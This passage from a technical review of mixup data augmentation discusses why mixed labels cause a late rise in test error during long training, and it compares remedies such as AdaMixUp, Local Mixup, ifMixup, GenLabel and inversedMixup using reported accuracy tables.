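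The same paper describes MixGuard, a privacy method that mixes hidden states in a language model without needing an interpolated label. A user keeps the first and last layers of the model and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the layers in between. Before sending them, the user's program combines the states of several texts with secret weights, so the server can't easily reconstruct any one text. When the results come back, the program approximately undoes the mixing, and a small extra model corrects some of the remaining error. Training then continues with the original text as the target. On four text generation tasks and four classification tasks, the fine-tuned models performed about as well as models trained without mixing.

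## Why can wrong labels help early in training and hurt later?

Liu and colleagues studied over-training with input mixup and found that test error falls at first but can rise again if training continues for long enough, giving a U-shaped curve. They attribute this to the network learning the correct part of the mixed labels first and the errors later. The curve is well documented for input mixing, but the explanation is less certain, and hidden mixing may not produce the curve at all.

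### How long is too long?

Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs. Liu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for up to 1,600 epochs, without the random cropping and flipping that many training recipes include. With input mixup, test accuracy began to fall at about epoch 200 and kept falling, but it stayed higher than with ordinary training until about epoch 400. Accuracy with ordinary training did not decline in this way.

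Each training length had ten new runs, and test accuracy was recorded at the epoch with the lowest training loss. The longer runs fitted the mixed labels better but did worse on the test set, so the drop in test accuracy was not caused by a failure to fit the training data.

With only 30% of the training images, the turn came after fewer epochs. Each epoch also contained fewer updates, so the difference is even larger if we count updates. Cropping and flipping the images delayed the turn, which came much later with 10% of CIFAR-10 than it had on a larger data set without these changes. The curve was still U-shaped when training ran for up to 7,000 epochs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the altered copies act like extra, correctly labelled data.

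The curve also appeared with other networks and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. But on the full SVHN training set, ordinary training got worse too. While accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images fell, accuracy on images with heavy random noise kept improving, which the label-noise explanation doesn't predict.

### One term fades and another grows

To explain the curve, Liu and colleagues analyse a simpler problem, predicting a number. A fixed function φ turns each input into a vector of d features, and training adjusts only the weights θ in the prediction θᵀφ(x). Mixing two inputs and their targets gives a target that equals the true value for the mixed input plus an error Z. The number of possible pairs is the square of the number of examples, so they assume there are more mixed examples than weights. The model then can't fit every target, and training can at best find a compromise between them.

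Let M = ΦΦᵀ/m, where the columns of Φ are the feature vectors of the m mixed examples. If gradient descent takes very small steps with learning rate η, the weights at time t satisfy

$$\theta_t - \theta^* = e^{-\eta M t}(\theta_0 - \theta^*) + \left(I - e^{-\eta M t}\right)\theta^{\text{noise}}.$$

Here θ₀ is the starting point, θ\* is the best fit to the true values of the mixes, and θ^noise is the best fit to the errors Z alone. The first term fades to zero, which moves the weights towards the clean solution θ\*. The second term starts at zero and grows to θ^noise. Training therefore ends at θ\* + θ^noise, which minimises the mixing loss.

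Liu and colleagues then bound the expected squared error on new, unmixed data, R_t:

$$R_t - R^* \le C_1\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left[a_k^2\,(\xi^2+\theta_k^{*2}) + (1-a_k)^2\,\frac{C_2}{\mu_k}\right] + \text{constant}, \qquad a_k = e^{-\eta\mu_k t}.$$

R\* is the error of the clean solution, ξ² is the variance of the random starting weights, and C₁ and C₂ limit the size of the features and of the squared label errors. Each μ_k, an eigenvalue of M, measures how much the features vary in one direction. The factor a_k falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the first part of each term shrinks while the second grows. The model learns slowly along directions with a small μ_k, and these directions can pick up the most noise, so they can produce a late rise.

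The turning point is easy to find if all the eigenvalues equal μ and the weights start at zero. Write S for ‖θ\*‖², the size of the clean solution, and N for dC₂/μ, the limit on the noise. Apart from the factor C₁ and the constant, the bound is then

$$S e^{-2\eta\mu t} + N\left(1-e^{-\eta\mu t}\right)^2, \qquad \text{with its lowest point at} \quad t = \frac{1}{\eta\mu}\ln\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right).$$

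With S = 1, three noise levels give:

| Noise N | Time of the lowest point, in units of 1/(ημ) | Lowest value | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

More noise makes the curve turn upward earlier and rise more steeply. At N = 0.1 the rise is barely visible. A higher learning rate also makes the turn come earlier, but it doesn't change the lowest value. In Liu and colleagues' model, the learning rate η and time t appear only as a product, so a lower rate follows the same path more slowly. The model therefore doesn't support their suggestion that cutting the learning rate at the bottom of the curve may lead to a lower minimum. Real training uses random batches, and a lower rate can help there for other reasons.

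A U-shaped upper bound doesn't prove that the error is U-shaped. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0 and has a clean value of 1. If the noise adds 0.5, the weight passes 1 on its way to 1.5, so its squared error falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 0.25. If the noise subtracts 0.5, the weight stops at 0.5, and its squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 without rising. The bound is the same in both cases because it ignores the sign of the noise. The error therefore rises late in training only if label errors push at least some weights past their clean values.

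### A test with a known answer

Liu and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data. A small "teacher" network with random weights assigned a number to each of 20 random inputs, and a "student" network with 100 hidden units learned from these examples. They froze the student's first layer so its features stayed fixed, as in the theory.

The student's test loss levelled off with ordinary training. With input mixup, it fell further and then rose, though mixup still did better overall. The rise began earlier when every mix was half and half than when λ was drawn uniformly. Across fixed ratios, it began earlier the closer λ was to one half, where the label error is largest.

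This is good evidence that label errors can change the shape of the curve when the features are fixed. An image classifier, however, learns its own features and usually trains with cross-entropy. Its accuracy drops only when the most likely class changes, whereas in regression any shift away from the true value adds to the error. The analysis also needs a true value at every mixed point, which many blends of two photographs don't have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression analysis may not fully explain the curve in classification.

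In another experiment, closer to practice, they trained on both original and mixed examples and varied the weight of the mixing loss. When it had twice the weight of the ordinary loss, the curve was almost the same as with input mixup alone. At a tenth of the weight, the turn came later, but accuracy still eventually fell. This fits the prediction that less noise delays the turn, but it would also fit any other harm that grows with the amount of mixing.

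### Switching mixing off partway

If the harm comes late, stopping the mixing before it starts should prevent it. Liu and colleagues switched from input mixup to ordinary training at various epochs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A well-timed switch prevented the decline. The network could miss the benefit of mixing if the switch came too early, and some of the damage could already have happened if it came too late.

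After the switch, the gradient quickly shrank to almost zero. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had already learned the clean pattern. Such a small gradient also means the network almost stopped changing, so the switch may work much like ending training at that point. The experiment shows that continued mixing causes the harm, but not that wrong labels are the reason.

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, found that turning input mixup off partway through training can help even in a run of normal length. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs without cropping or flipping. Turning mixup off at epoch 125 gave substantially higher test accuracy than keeping it on throughout. With cropping and flipping, turning it off at epoch 150 gave higher accuracy on all four networks they tried, most clearly on the two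 simpler ones. Liu and colleagues' networks had not begun to decline by epoch 150, so some of the gain may come from finishing on real images with hard labels rather than from avoiding a late decline.

### Are wrong labels the cause?

Zou and colleagues offer another reason for the early benefit. Suppose most cows in the training set are brown and a few are black. Under ordinary training, their two-layer model quickly learns the common feature, then fits the few black cows by memorising irrelevant details of those images, so it gets nearly half of new black cows wrong. Input mixup puts common and rare features into the same example, so learning one helps the model learn the other. Zou and colleagues prove that this happens early in training. Their model learns its own features, unlike Liu and colleagues' regression.

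The early benefit doesn't seem to need accurate labels. In one test, Zou and colleagues drew the ratio for the images and the ratio for the labels independently, each between 0.5 and 1. A 90/10 mix could get a 50/50 label, yet independent ratios worked about as well as matching ones. The image with more weight in the mix always kept at least half of the label, so the most likely class may matter more than the exact proportions.

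The late decline is unlikely to come from the network memorising individual wrong labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 2.5 billion ordered pairs. A run of 1,600 epochs uses about 80 million mixes, enough to cover about 3% of those pairs, so the network rarely sees the same pair twice. It could still learn errors that follow a consistent pattern across many mixes, or memorise the source images, since each one appears in about 3,200 mixes.

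Some evidence supports the second possibility. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how well a network can learn labels assigned to images at random. On CIFAR-100, stronger input mixup reduced memorisation, but a substantial amount remained even at α = 10. The experiment doesn't show whether memorised images cause the late decline.

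Accuracy can also fall late in training without any mixing. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a simple network trained for a very long time on MNIST reached high test accuracy and then lost some of it, while its training accuracy stayed nearly perfect. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) gives a theory of how this can happen in networks that learn their own features. Useful features form quickly, overfitting develops slowly, and the network can eventually "unlearn" the features. On CIFAR-10, though, accuracy didn't fall with ordinary training over the same period as with mixing, so mixing must have contributed to the decline there.

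### Does hidden mixing get worse too?

Verma and colleagues trained their 18-layer network for 1,200 epochs in the main CIFAR-10 experiment and for 2,000 in a separate one. Manifold Mixup and input mixup both had lower error in the longer runs (2.77% against 2.95% for Manifold Mixup, and 3.25% against 3.82% for input mixup). Since input mixup didn't get worse with longer training, these runs can't show that mixing hidden representations prevents such a decline.

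The learning rate may be part of the reason. In the 1,200-epoch runs, Verma and colleagues divided it by ten at epochs 400 and 800. In the regression model, that is equivalent to only 400 + 40 + 4 = 444 epochs at the initial rate. But the learning rate can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues still found a U-shaped curve in experiments with squared error where they divided the rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

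*OpenMixup* (2022), a benchmark of mixing methods, has a more useful comparison. It includes separate training runs of four lengths, all with cropping and flipping. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNeXt-50, a 50-layer network.

| Training | 200 epochs | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.37 | 80.24 | 81.09 | 81.32 |
| Input mixup | 81.18 | 82.54 | 82.10 | 81.77 |
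| Manifold Mixup | 81.59 | 82.56 | 82.88 | 83.28 |

Input mixup performed best at 400 epochs and then lost 0.8 points, while Manifold Mixup was still improving at 1,200. Manifold Mixup also used stronger mixing (α = 2 instead of 1), which should make its results start to decline earlier if the labels are equally wrong in both methods. But the benchmark doesn't report the spread between runs, and the contrast appeared in only one of four combinations of network and data set. In the other three, neither method finished more than about 0.2 points below its best result. *AutoMix* (2021) contains the same figures for these methods, so it doesn't count as a second test.

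With hidden mixing, wrong labels could plausibly do less harm late in training because the lower layers can adapt. In the regression model the features are fixed, so θ\* and θ^noise are too. In hidden mixing, training also changes the representations, for example by flattening them, which might shrink the errors that drive the late rise. But labels that fit the training images can still be wrong for new ones, so accuracy might still fall late in training.

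Manifold Mixup also doesn't isolate the effect of hidden mixing, because it usually mixes raw inputs in some batches. A clearer test would mix only in hidden layers and train on 30% of CIFAR-10 for 1,600 epochs without cropping or flipping, the conditions under which input mixup declined early.

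## Do remedies for wrong labels work?

Several remedies beat plain mixing, mostly by one or two percentage points of accuracy, but few experiments show that better labels caused the improvement. A remedy can change the mixing ratio, the choice of pairs or the label itself. Most of the evidence comes from mixing raw inputs, and the clearest attempt to apply a remedy in a hidden layer went badly.

### Changing the mixing ratio

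AdaMixUp, by Guo and colleagues, mixes input images in a ratio that depends on the pair. It adds a policy generator and an intrusion discriminator to the classifier. The policy generator is a network that takes two images and outputs two positive numbers, a and Δ, whose sum is at most 1. AdaMixUp then draws the first image's weight uniformly between a and a + Δ. The intrusion discriminator classifies images as mixed or real, and shares all its layers except the last with the classifier.

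Training alternates between two steps. One lowers the classification loss on the original images and on the mixes, whose labels still follow the linear rule. The other lowers the intrusion loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log p(\text{mixed}\mid \tilde{x})\;-\;\mathbb{E}\log p(\text{real}\mid x),$$

where p is the discriminator's probability. (The printed formula omits the minus signs.) The generator and the discriminator work together, since both lower this loss. The generator therefore learns to produce mixes that are easy to recognise as mixes. The idea is that such a mix isn't a valid example, so it has no true label for the interpolated one to contradict.

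The table shows test error in per cent and the average range of ratios that the generator settled on.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Input mixup | AdaMixUp | Learned ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.497 to 0.507 |
| SVHN | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 | 0.924 to 0.935 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 | 0.484 to 0.513 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.60 | 21.14 | 20.97 | 0.484 to 0.518 |
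| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 | 0.493 to 0.497 |

AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight data sets that Guo and colleagues tried. The comparison somewhat favors AdaMixUp, because they ran input mixup with its default α and because AdaMixUp also trains on the original images, which standard input mixup does not. They also did not report the spread between runs, so the small gain on CIFAR-100 could be noise.

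Although the method is meant to adapt to each pair, the average range of ratios it learned was surprisingly narrow and close to one half on seven of the eight data sets. This may be because nothing in the loss rewards a wide range. On MNIST, the generator settled on the ratio at which a 1 and a 5 combine into something like an 8, the example that Guo and colleagues use to illustrate intrusion. The discriminator may have been able to identify the mix without detecting the 8. In an even mix, any stroke that belongs to only one digit is half as bright as normal, so grey strokes would distinguish the mix from an unmixed image, whatever digit a person would see in it.

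Guo and colleagues also removed the discriminator. The error rose to 3.83% on CIFAR-10, where the method still had more than half of its advantage over input mixup, and to 24.75% on CIFAR-100, which is much worse than input mixup. This may be because the generator was then trained only to lower the classification loss. That loss is easiest to lower with ratios near 0 or 1, which make the label almost hard and the training close to ordinary training.

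The discriminator was much less useful in hidden layers. In the test described earlier, the error was 4.94% on CIFAR-10 and 22.21% on CIFAR-100, lower than with ordinary training but higher than with plain input mixup.

By the formula above, the intrusion loss of about 0.49 in that test corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 78%. This is much better than always guessing 50/50, which would give a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The remedy clearly did not transfer to the last layer, but this could be because the discriminator's last step is linear rather than because collisions are frequent.

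The Adversarial Mixing Policy takes a very different approach, and does apply to hidden layers. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mixing Policy for Relaxing Locally Linear Constraints in Mixup*, designed it for text classifiers that mix either word vectors or the last hidden layer. It draws λ as usual and sets the label. It then shifts the ratio for the representation only, in the direction that raises the loss 𝓛:

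$$\lambda' = \lambda + \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lambda}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.002.$$

The method limits the gradient to a size of 1, so a 75/25 mix can shift only as far as 75.2/24.8 or 74.8/25.2. The network trains on whichever version has the higher loss.

So small a shift can't repair a label that is off by 0.25. It also pays no attention to the truth, since it makes the label harder for the current network to fit. At best, the method teaches the network to tolerate slightly inexact labels. These are the error rates for mixing in the last hidden layer, over ten runs:

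| Network | Data set | Without mixing | With mixing | With the adversarial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | TREC questions | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| BERT | SST-2 film reviews | 6.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Convolutional, pretrained word vectors | TREC questions | 7.9 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Convolutional, random word vectors | SST-2 film reviews | 17.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Convolutional, random word vectors | MR film reviews | 24.2 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

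The largest gain, from 6.7% to 4.6%, comes from the network on which Liu and colleagues tuned the method, and they say the tuning may have inflated the gain. In the last two rows, which are the most relevant here, mixing raised the error on positive and negative reviews, and the adversarial shift did not reverse any of that increase.

It seemed to help more when there was little data. With 160 labelled TREC questions, BERT's error fell from 51.0% to 42.1%, although both figures varied by about 7 points between runs. With 270 questions it fell from 10.2% to 9.2%, and with the full set it fell by only 0.1 points.

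### Changing the pair

If mixing distant examples causes wrong labels, mixing only close neighbours might prevent them. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022) call this Local Mixup in *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality*. They mix raw inputs and keep the linear label, but multiply each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks as the distance between the two inputs grows. The weight can be 1 for close pairs and 0 for the rest, or fall smoothly as exp(−c·d), where d is the distance and c is a constant.

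They first tried a strict distance limit on two interlocking spirals, one per class. A line between distant points on one spiral often crosses the other, so input mixup should produce many wrong labels on this data set. Over 1,000 runs, the best limit excluded more than three quarters of the pairs and gave a clearly lower error than mixing all pairs, which was still better than ordinary training.

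The benefit almost disappeared on real images:

| Data set | Ordinary training | Input mixup | Local Mixup, smooth weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98 ± 0.03 | 4.13 ± 0.03 | 4.03 ± 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 6.36 ± 0.16 | 5.97 ± 0.20 |
| SVHN | 10.01 ± 0.15 | 8.31 ± 0.14 | 8.20 ± 0.13 |

Only the CIFAR-10 gain over input mixup is clearly larger than its margin of error, and Baena and colleagues chose the constant c by its test error, which makes the result look better than it should. Strict limits on the distance between mixed examples did not improve results on these images, and sometimes did no better than ordinary training. Baena and colleagues suggest that mixing distant examples may be useful regularisation even if some of the mixes intrude.

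The smooth version also barely favours close pairs. For CIFAR-10, c was 0.003, and in a related experiment on the same images, a distance limit of 50 admitted every pair. If the distances are on the same scale, even the most distant pair kept a weight of at least exp(−0.003 × 50), or 86%, so the method was close to ordinary input mixup.

That related experiment measured how close same-class mixes come to another class. The smallest reported gap between two CIFAR-10 classes was about 13.7 for the original images and about 9.1 once every same-class mix was included. The classes moved closer but did not touch, which agrees with the distances that Chidambaram and colleagues measured in pixel space. Local Mixup may therefore have had few collisions to prevent.

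*IntraMix* (Zheng, Wang and Liu, 2024) mixes only nodes with the same label, to help classify nodes in a graph when only a few have labels. A network first predicts labels for the others. IntraMix then averages the input features of two nodes with the same given or predicted label, and gives the new node that label. It connects the new node to two existing nodes of the same class, chosen because the network's prediction for them stayed the same when different random units were switched off.

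Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes guessed labels more accurate. They model the error in each label as independent noise with a normal distribution, and show that averaging multiplies its typical size by

$$\sqrt{\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2}.$$

This is 0.71 for an even mix and 0.91 for a 90/10 mix. By their formula, an even mix has less noise than a single source only 61% of the time. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since one network predicts all the labels. If it mislabels a whole group of biology papers as chemistry, averaging two of them produces another example wrongly labeled chemistry.

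With a standard graph network, IntraMix raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.3% on Cora, from 70.3% to 74.8% on CiteSeer and from 79.1% to 83.0% on Pubmed, which are all networks of research papers. GraphMix, which uses hidden mixing between examples of any class, scored 82.3%, 74.6% and 82.8%. The two methods score almost the same on CiteSeer and Pubmed, so restricting mixing to examples of the same class does not seem to matter much there. IntraMix also adds guessed labels, nodes and edges, any of which could explain part of its gain.

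### A mix that cannot collide

*ifMixup* (Guo and Mao, 2021) mixes whole graphs at the input in a way that provably avoids collisions. It adds unconnected dummy nodes to the smaller graph until both graphs have the same size, lines up the nodes in an arbitrary order, and averages the node features and the edges, counting an existing edge as 1 and a missing edge as 0.

At λ = 0.75, an edge in both graphs gets the weight 1, an edge only in the first gets 0.75, an edge only in the second gets 0.25, and a pair of nodes that neither graph connects gets 0. Anyone who sees these weights can work out both original graphs. This fails at λ = 0.5, because both kinds of unshared edge get the same weight, but a λ drawn from a continuous distribution is almost never exactly 0.5. The node features are also recoverable if they come from a finite, linearly independent set, such as one-hot codes for types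 of atom. Under these conditions, no mix can match a training graph or a mix of a different pair.

The theorem makes each mixed graph traceable to its sources, so the same graph can't get conflicting labels. The label can still be wrong, because the proof doesn't depend on what the labels are. A mix with an edge weight of 0.75 can't be a real graph, because real graphs have no such edges. The mixes in which Ling and colleagues' graphs lost their rings sharply lowered accuracy, but they too could have been fully traceable.

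The guarantee doesn't extend to hidden layers either. Hidden vectors don't come from a small set of codes, and a network may compute the same vector from a mixed graph as from a real one.

ifMixup nevertheless did well on ordinary benchmarks. The table compares its accuracy with the hidden mixing of graph vectors by Wang and colleagues, using the same graph network.

| Data set | Without mixing | Hidden mixing | ifMixup |
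|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (molecules) | 80.4 | 80.8 | 81.9 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 80.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.9 |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 54.1 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| IMDB-B (actor networks) | 75.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |

ifMixup beat hidden mixing on all eight data sets, with each of two kinds of graph network. On the six sets of molecules and proteins, both methods did well with λ drawn from Beta(20, 1), which gives one graph 95% of the weight on average. With a uniform λ or Beta(2, 2), hidden mixing lost accuracy on five of the six, while ifMixup was hardly affected. This might reflect the lack of conflicting labels, but Guo and Mao did not test that directly. Input mixing also produces more varied training graphs, since a different node order gives a different mix of the same pair. Shuffling the order in every epoch lowered accuracy on NCI1 from 81.9% to 81.4% in an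 8-layer network, but raised it from 82.0% to 82.2% in a 16-layer one.

### Changing the label

GenLabel, by Sohn and colleagues, keeps the mix and recalculates its label. It first estimates how the inputs of each class are distributed, using either a bell curve for the whole class or a small one around every example. If p_c(x̃) is the estimated density of class c at the mixed point, the new label gives that class

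$$\frac{p_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_{j} p_j(\tilde{x})}.$$

Suppose two classes are centred at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. At the point 0.6, the linear label gives the second class 60%, while GenLabel gives it 92%. At 0.75, GenLabel gives it 99.8%. If a third class is by far the densest at the mixed point, GenLabel gives nearly all the weight to that class, whereas the linear label only gives weight to the two classes that were mixed.

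The three points at −1, 0 and 1 show what this can correct. The outer points belong to class A and the middle one to class B. Consider a position at distance s from the middle, with λ uniform and every pair equally common. Mixes of A with B that land there have a label that is a share s of A. Mixes of the two outer points also land there, half as densely, and their label is always 100% A. The average label is therefore

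$$\frac{s + \tfrac12}{1 + \tfrac12} = \frac{2s+1}{3}$$

of A, which reaches one half at s = 1/4. Without the mixes of the outer points, it would reach one half at s = 1/2, exactly midway between the classes. A classifier that followed these averages would move its boundary halfway towards the B example. Sohn and colleagues' one-parameter classifier moves less, so its margin falls only from 1/2 to 7/16.

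GenLabel would remove most of this conflict. With a bell curve of width 0.2 around each example, class A's density at the middle point is about four millionths of class B's, so an even mix of the outer points gets the label B. A single bell curve for all of class A would give a less reliable result, because it would be centred on the B example.

Sohn and colleagues tested GenLabel with logistic regression on 109 small data sets, mixing only raw inputs. The table shows the share of data sets on which GenLabel was more than half a point better or worse than each alternative.

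| Alternative | GenLabel better | Within half a point | GenLabel worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input mixup | 59.6% | 17.4% | 23.0% |
| Input mixup without third-class collisions | 56.9% | 16.5% | 26.6% |
| AdaMixUp | 46.8% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| Classifying by estimated densities alone | 44.0% | 23.9% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary training | 37.6% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

GenLabel usually improved on input mixup, but it beat ordinary training only slightly more often than it lost to it. On small tabular data sets, training without mixing would often have worked as well. The selection of data sets also favours GenLabel, because Sohn and colleagues started with 160 and kept only those where the estimated densities classified at least 95% of the training examples correctly. They also blended the new label with the linear one and tuned the proportion for each data set.

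When densities are hard to estimate directly from the data, the method fits them to the hidden representations of a second network, trained without mixing. The mixed raw input is passed through that network to get its label. The second network is frozen because the densities would go out of date if its layers changed. But the label then describes a point in a different space from the one where the classifier is learning.

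A simpler correction is to give the mix the hard label of whichever example weighs more. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *AdaMixup*, a different method from the older one whose name differs by one capital letter. Its main purpose is to protect privacy by stopping an attacker from working out which images were in the training set. It mixes raw images, and λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 during training. At λ = 1 the formula leaves the first image unchanged, and at λ = 0.1 the result is 90% the second image, so the mixing is strongest around the middle of training, although *AdaMixup* describes the schedule as strong mixing followed by weaker mixing.

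Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.95% with ordinary training, 61.32% with input mixup and 61.21% with the new method. These classifiers are weak, so the comparison isn't very informative, but it is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that giving a mixed image the hard label of its more heavily weighted source barely improves accuracy. That label is also still wrong when the mix belongs to a third class. SelectMix, from the same year, corrects labels that were wrong before mixing, which is a different problem.

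inversedMixup has a language model choose a hard label after decoding the mix into a sentence. As mentioned earlier, Kong and colleagues found that these labels gave higher accuracy than interpolated ones at every fixed ratio they tried. The table shows the accuracy of the full method in per cent, first with Llama-3-8B choosing the labels and then with the stronger GPT-4o.

| Data set | Training examples | Without mixing | Hidden mixing | inversedMixup | With GPT-4o labels |
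|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 1 per class | 47.7 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Yahoo | Full set | 69.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| TREC | 1 per class | 36.8 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| TREC | Full set | 96.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 96.6 |
| AG News | 1 per class | 70.1 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 69.4 |
| AG News | Full set | 90.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

inversedMixup had higher average accuracy than hidden mixing throughout, and on the full Yahoo and TREC sets it turned a loss into a gain. On the full AG News set it was still slightly below ordinary training. With 1, 5 or 10 examples per class, its advantage over hidden mixing was statistically significant in five of nine comparisons.

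Some of the gain could come from the language model's existing knowledge. To give a rough idea of how much this helps, Kong and colleagues used the language model to write new examples for each class without any mixing. With one Yahoo example per class, this reached 52.9%, which is more than two thirds of the gain from 47.7% to 54.9%. On TREC it lowered accuracy to 33.5%, so existing knowledge can't explain all of the gains.

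The GPT-4o column is harder to explain. If wrong labels were still lowering the classifier's accuracy, a better labeller should have raised it, but accuracy mostly stayed the same. It fell by 8 points on AG News with one example per class, where the runs varied by about 7 points. Llama's labels may already have been good enough for these broad classes, or the decoded sentences, rather than their labels, may now be limiting accuracy.

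### Are even mixes the safest or the riskiest?

AdaMixUp mostly settled on mixing ratios near one half, but Kong and colleagues found the most intrusion at those ratios. At face value, the two results conflict on whether even mixes are a good choice.

A 50/50 label may be acceptable for an even mix in AdaMixUp but wrong in inversedMixup. AdaMixUp's generator selects mixes that are unlike real data, and a picture halfway between two photographs is usually the most obvious double exposure. If the mix is far from any real data, AdaMixUp treats its interpolated label as a harmless constraint. The decoder in inversedMixup has to turn every vector into a fluent sentence, however far that vector is from any real one. When it turns an even mix into a real question, the question usually has one class, so a 50/50 label fits it badly.

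The scoring also differs. The judge's tolerance for small errors could by itself increase reported intrusion near one half. AdaMixUp's discriminator checks only whether the point looks mixed, without using the label.

For ordinary hidden mixing, how evenly to mix depends on whether the mixed vectors are far from real ones. When they are far, near-equal mixes are reasonable, which fits Manifold Mixup's good results with α = 2 on small images. Lighter mixing is safer when the mixed vectors are close to real ones, as it was for Wang and colleagues' graph vectors. This shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because AdaMixUp's ratios on SVHN were about 0.93 for no obvious reason.

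### Which remedies would help where small changes flip the label?

The experiments above report only overall accuracy, so we have to judge each remedy by how it works. I expect most to help little and some to make matters worse.

Small changes to the mixing ratio are not enough to correct wrong labels. When the true label jumps somewhere between two examples and λ is uniform, the linear label is off by at least 0.25 on average, more than a hundred times the largest shift that the Adversarial Mixing Policy allows. AdaMixUp's even mixes are no better if they count as valid examples, because a 50/50 label is then off by 0.5 wherever the jump is. Light mixing is more promising, though it makes training much more like ordinary training. If one graph keeps 95% of the weight, an edge that decides its class also keeps at least 95% of its strength, so a label of 95% for that class is nearly right.

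Local Mixup favours the pairs that are most likely to lie on either side of a label change. Random pairing rarely joins a sentence with an edited copy that has the opposite label, but a strict version of Local Mixup would often do so if the two were nearest neighbours. It would also avoid long lines that cross small regions of another class, so it could help or hurt overall.

Mixing within a class, as IntraMix does, avoids joining the twins, but in wordMixup "really good" mixed with "not bad" would still conflict with "not good" mixed with "really bad". Mixing only close neighbours of the same class would avoid most of these errors. But every mix would then have a hard label, so the method would lose the interpolated labels that seemed to provide much of the benefit.

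GenLabel relies on nearby points having similar labels. If its bell curves are at least as wide as the distance between "good" and "not good", both classes will have similar densities around the pair, and the new label will be close to 50/50 on both sides of the point where the true label flips. Very narrow curves would give useful labels only if there were examples almost everywhere.

Relabelling decoded text is the most promising remedy for labels that negation makes wrong. A language model can read the "not" in a decoded sentence and label the sentence accordingly. If the decoder drops the "not" by mistake, the label still matches the sentence that the classifier trains on. Testing on contrast sets would show whether relabelling improves predictions for both sentences when a small edit flips the correct label. Molecules are harder to relabel, because decoding a mixed vector into a valid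 structure would not reveal that structure's potency. A reliable label near an activity cliff would probably have to come from a laboratory measurement.
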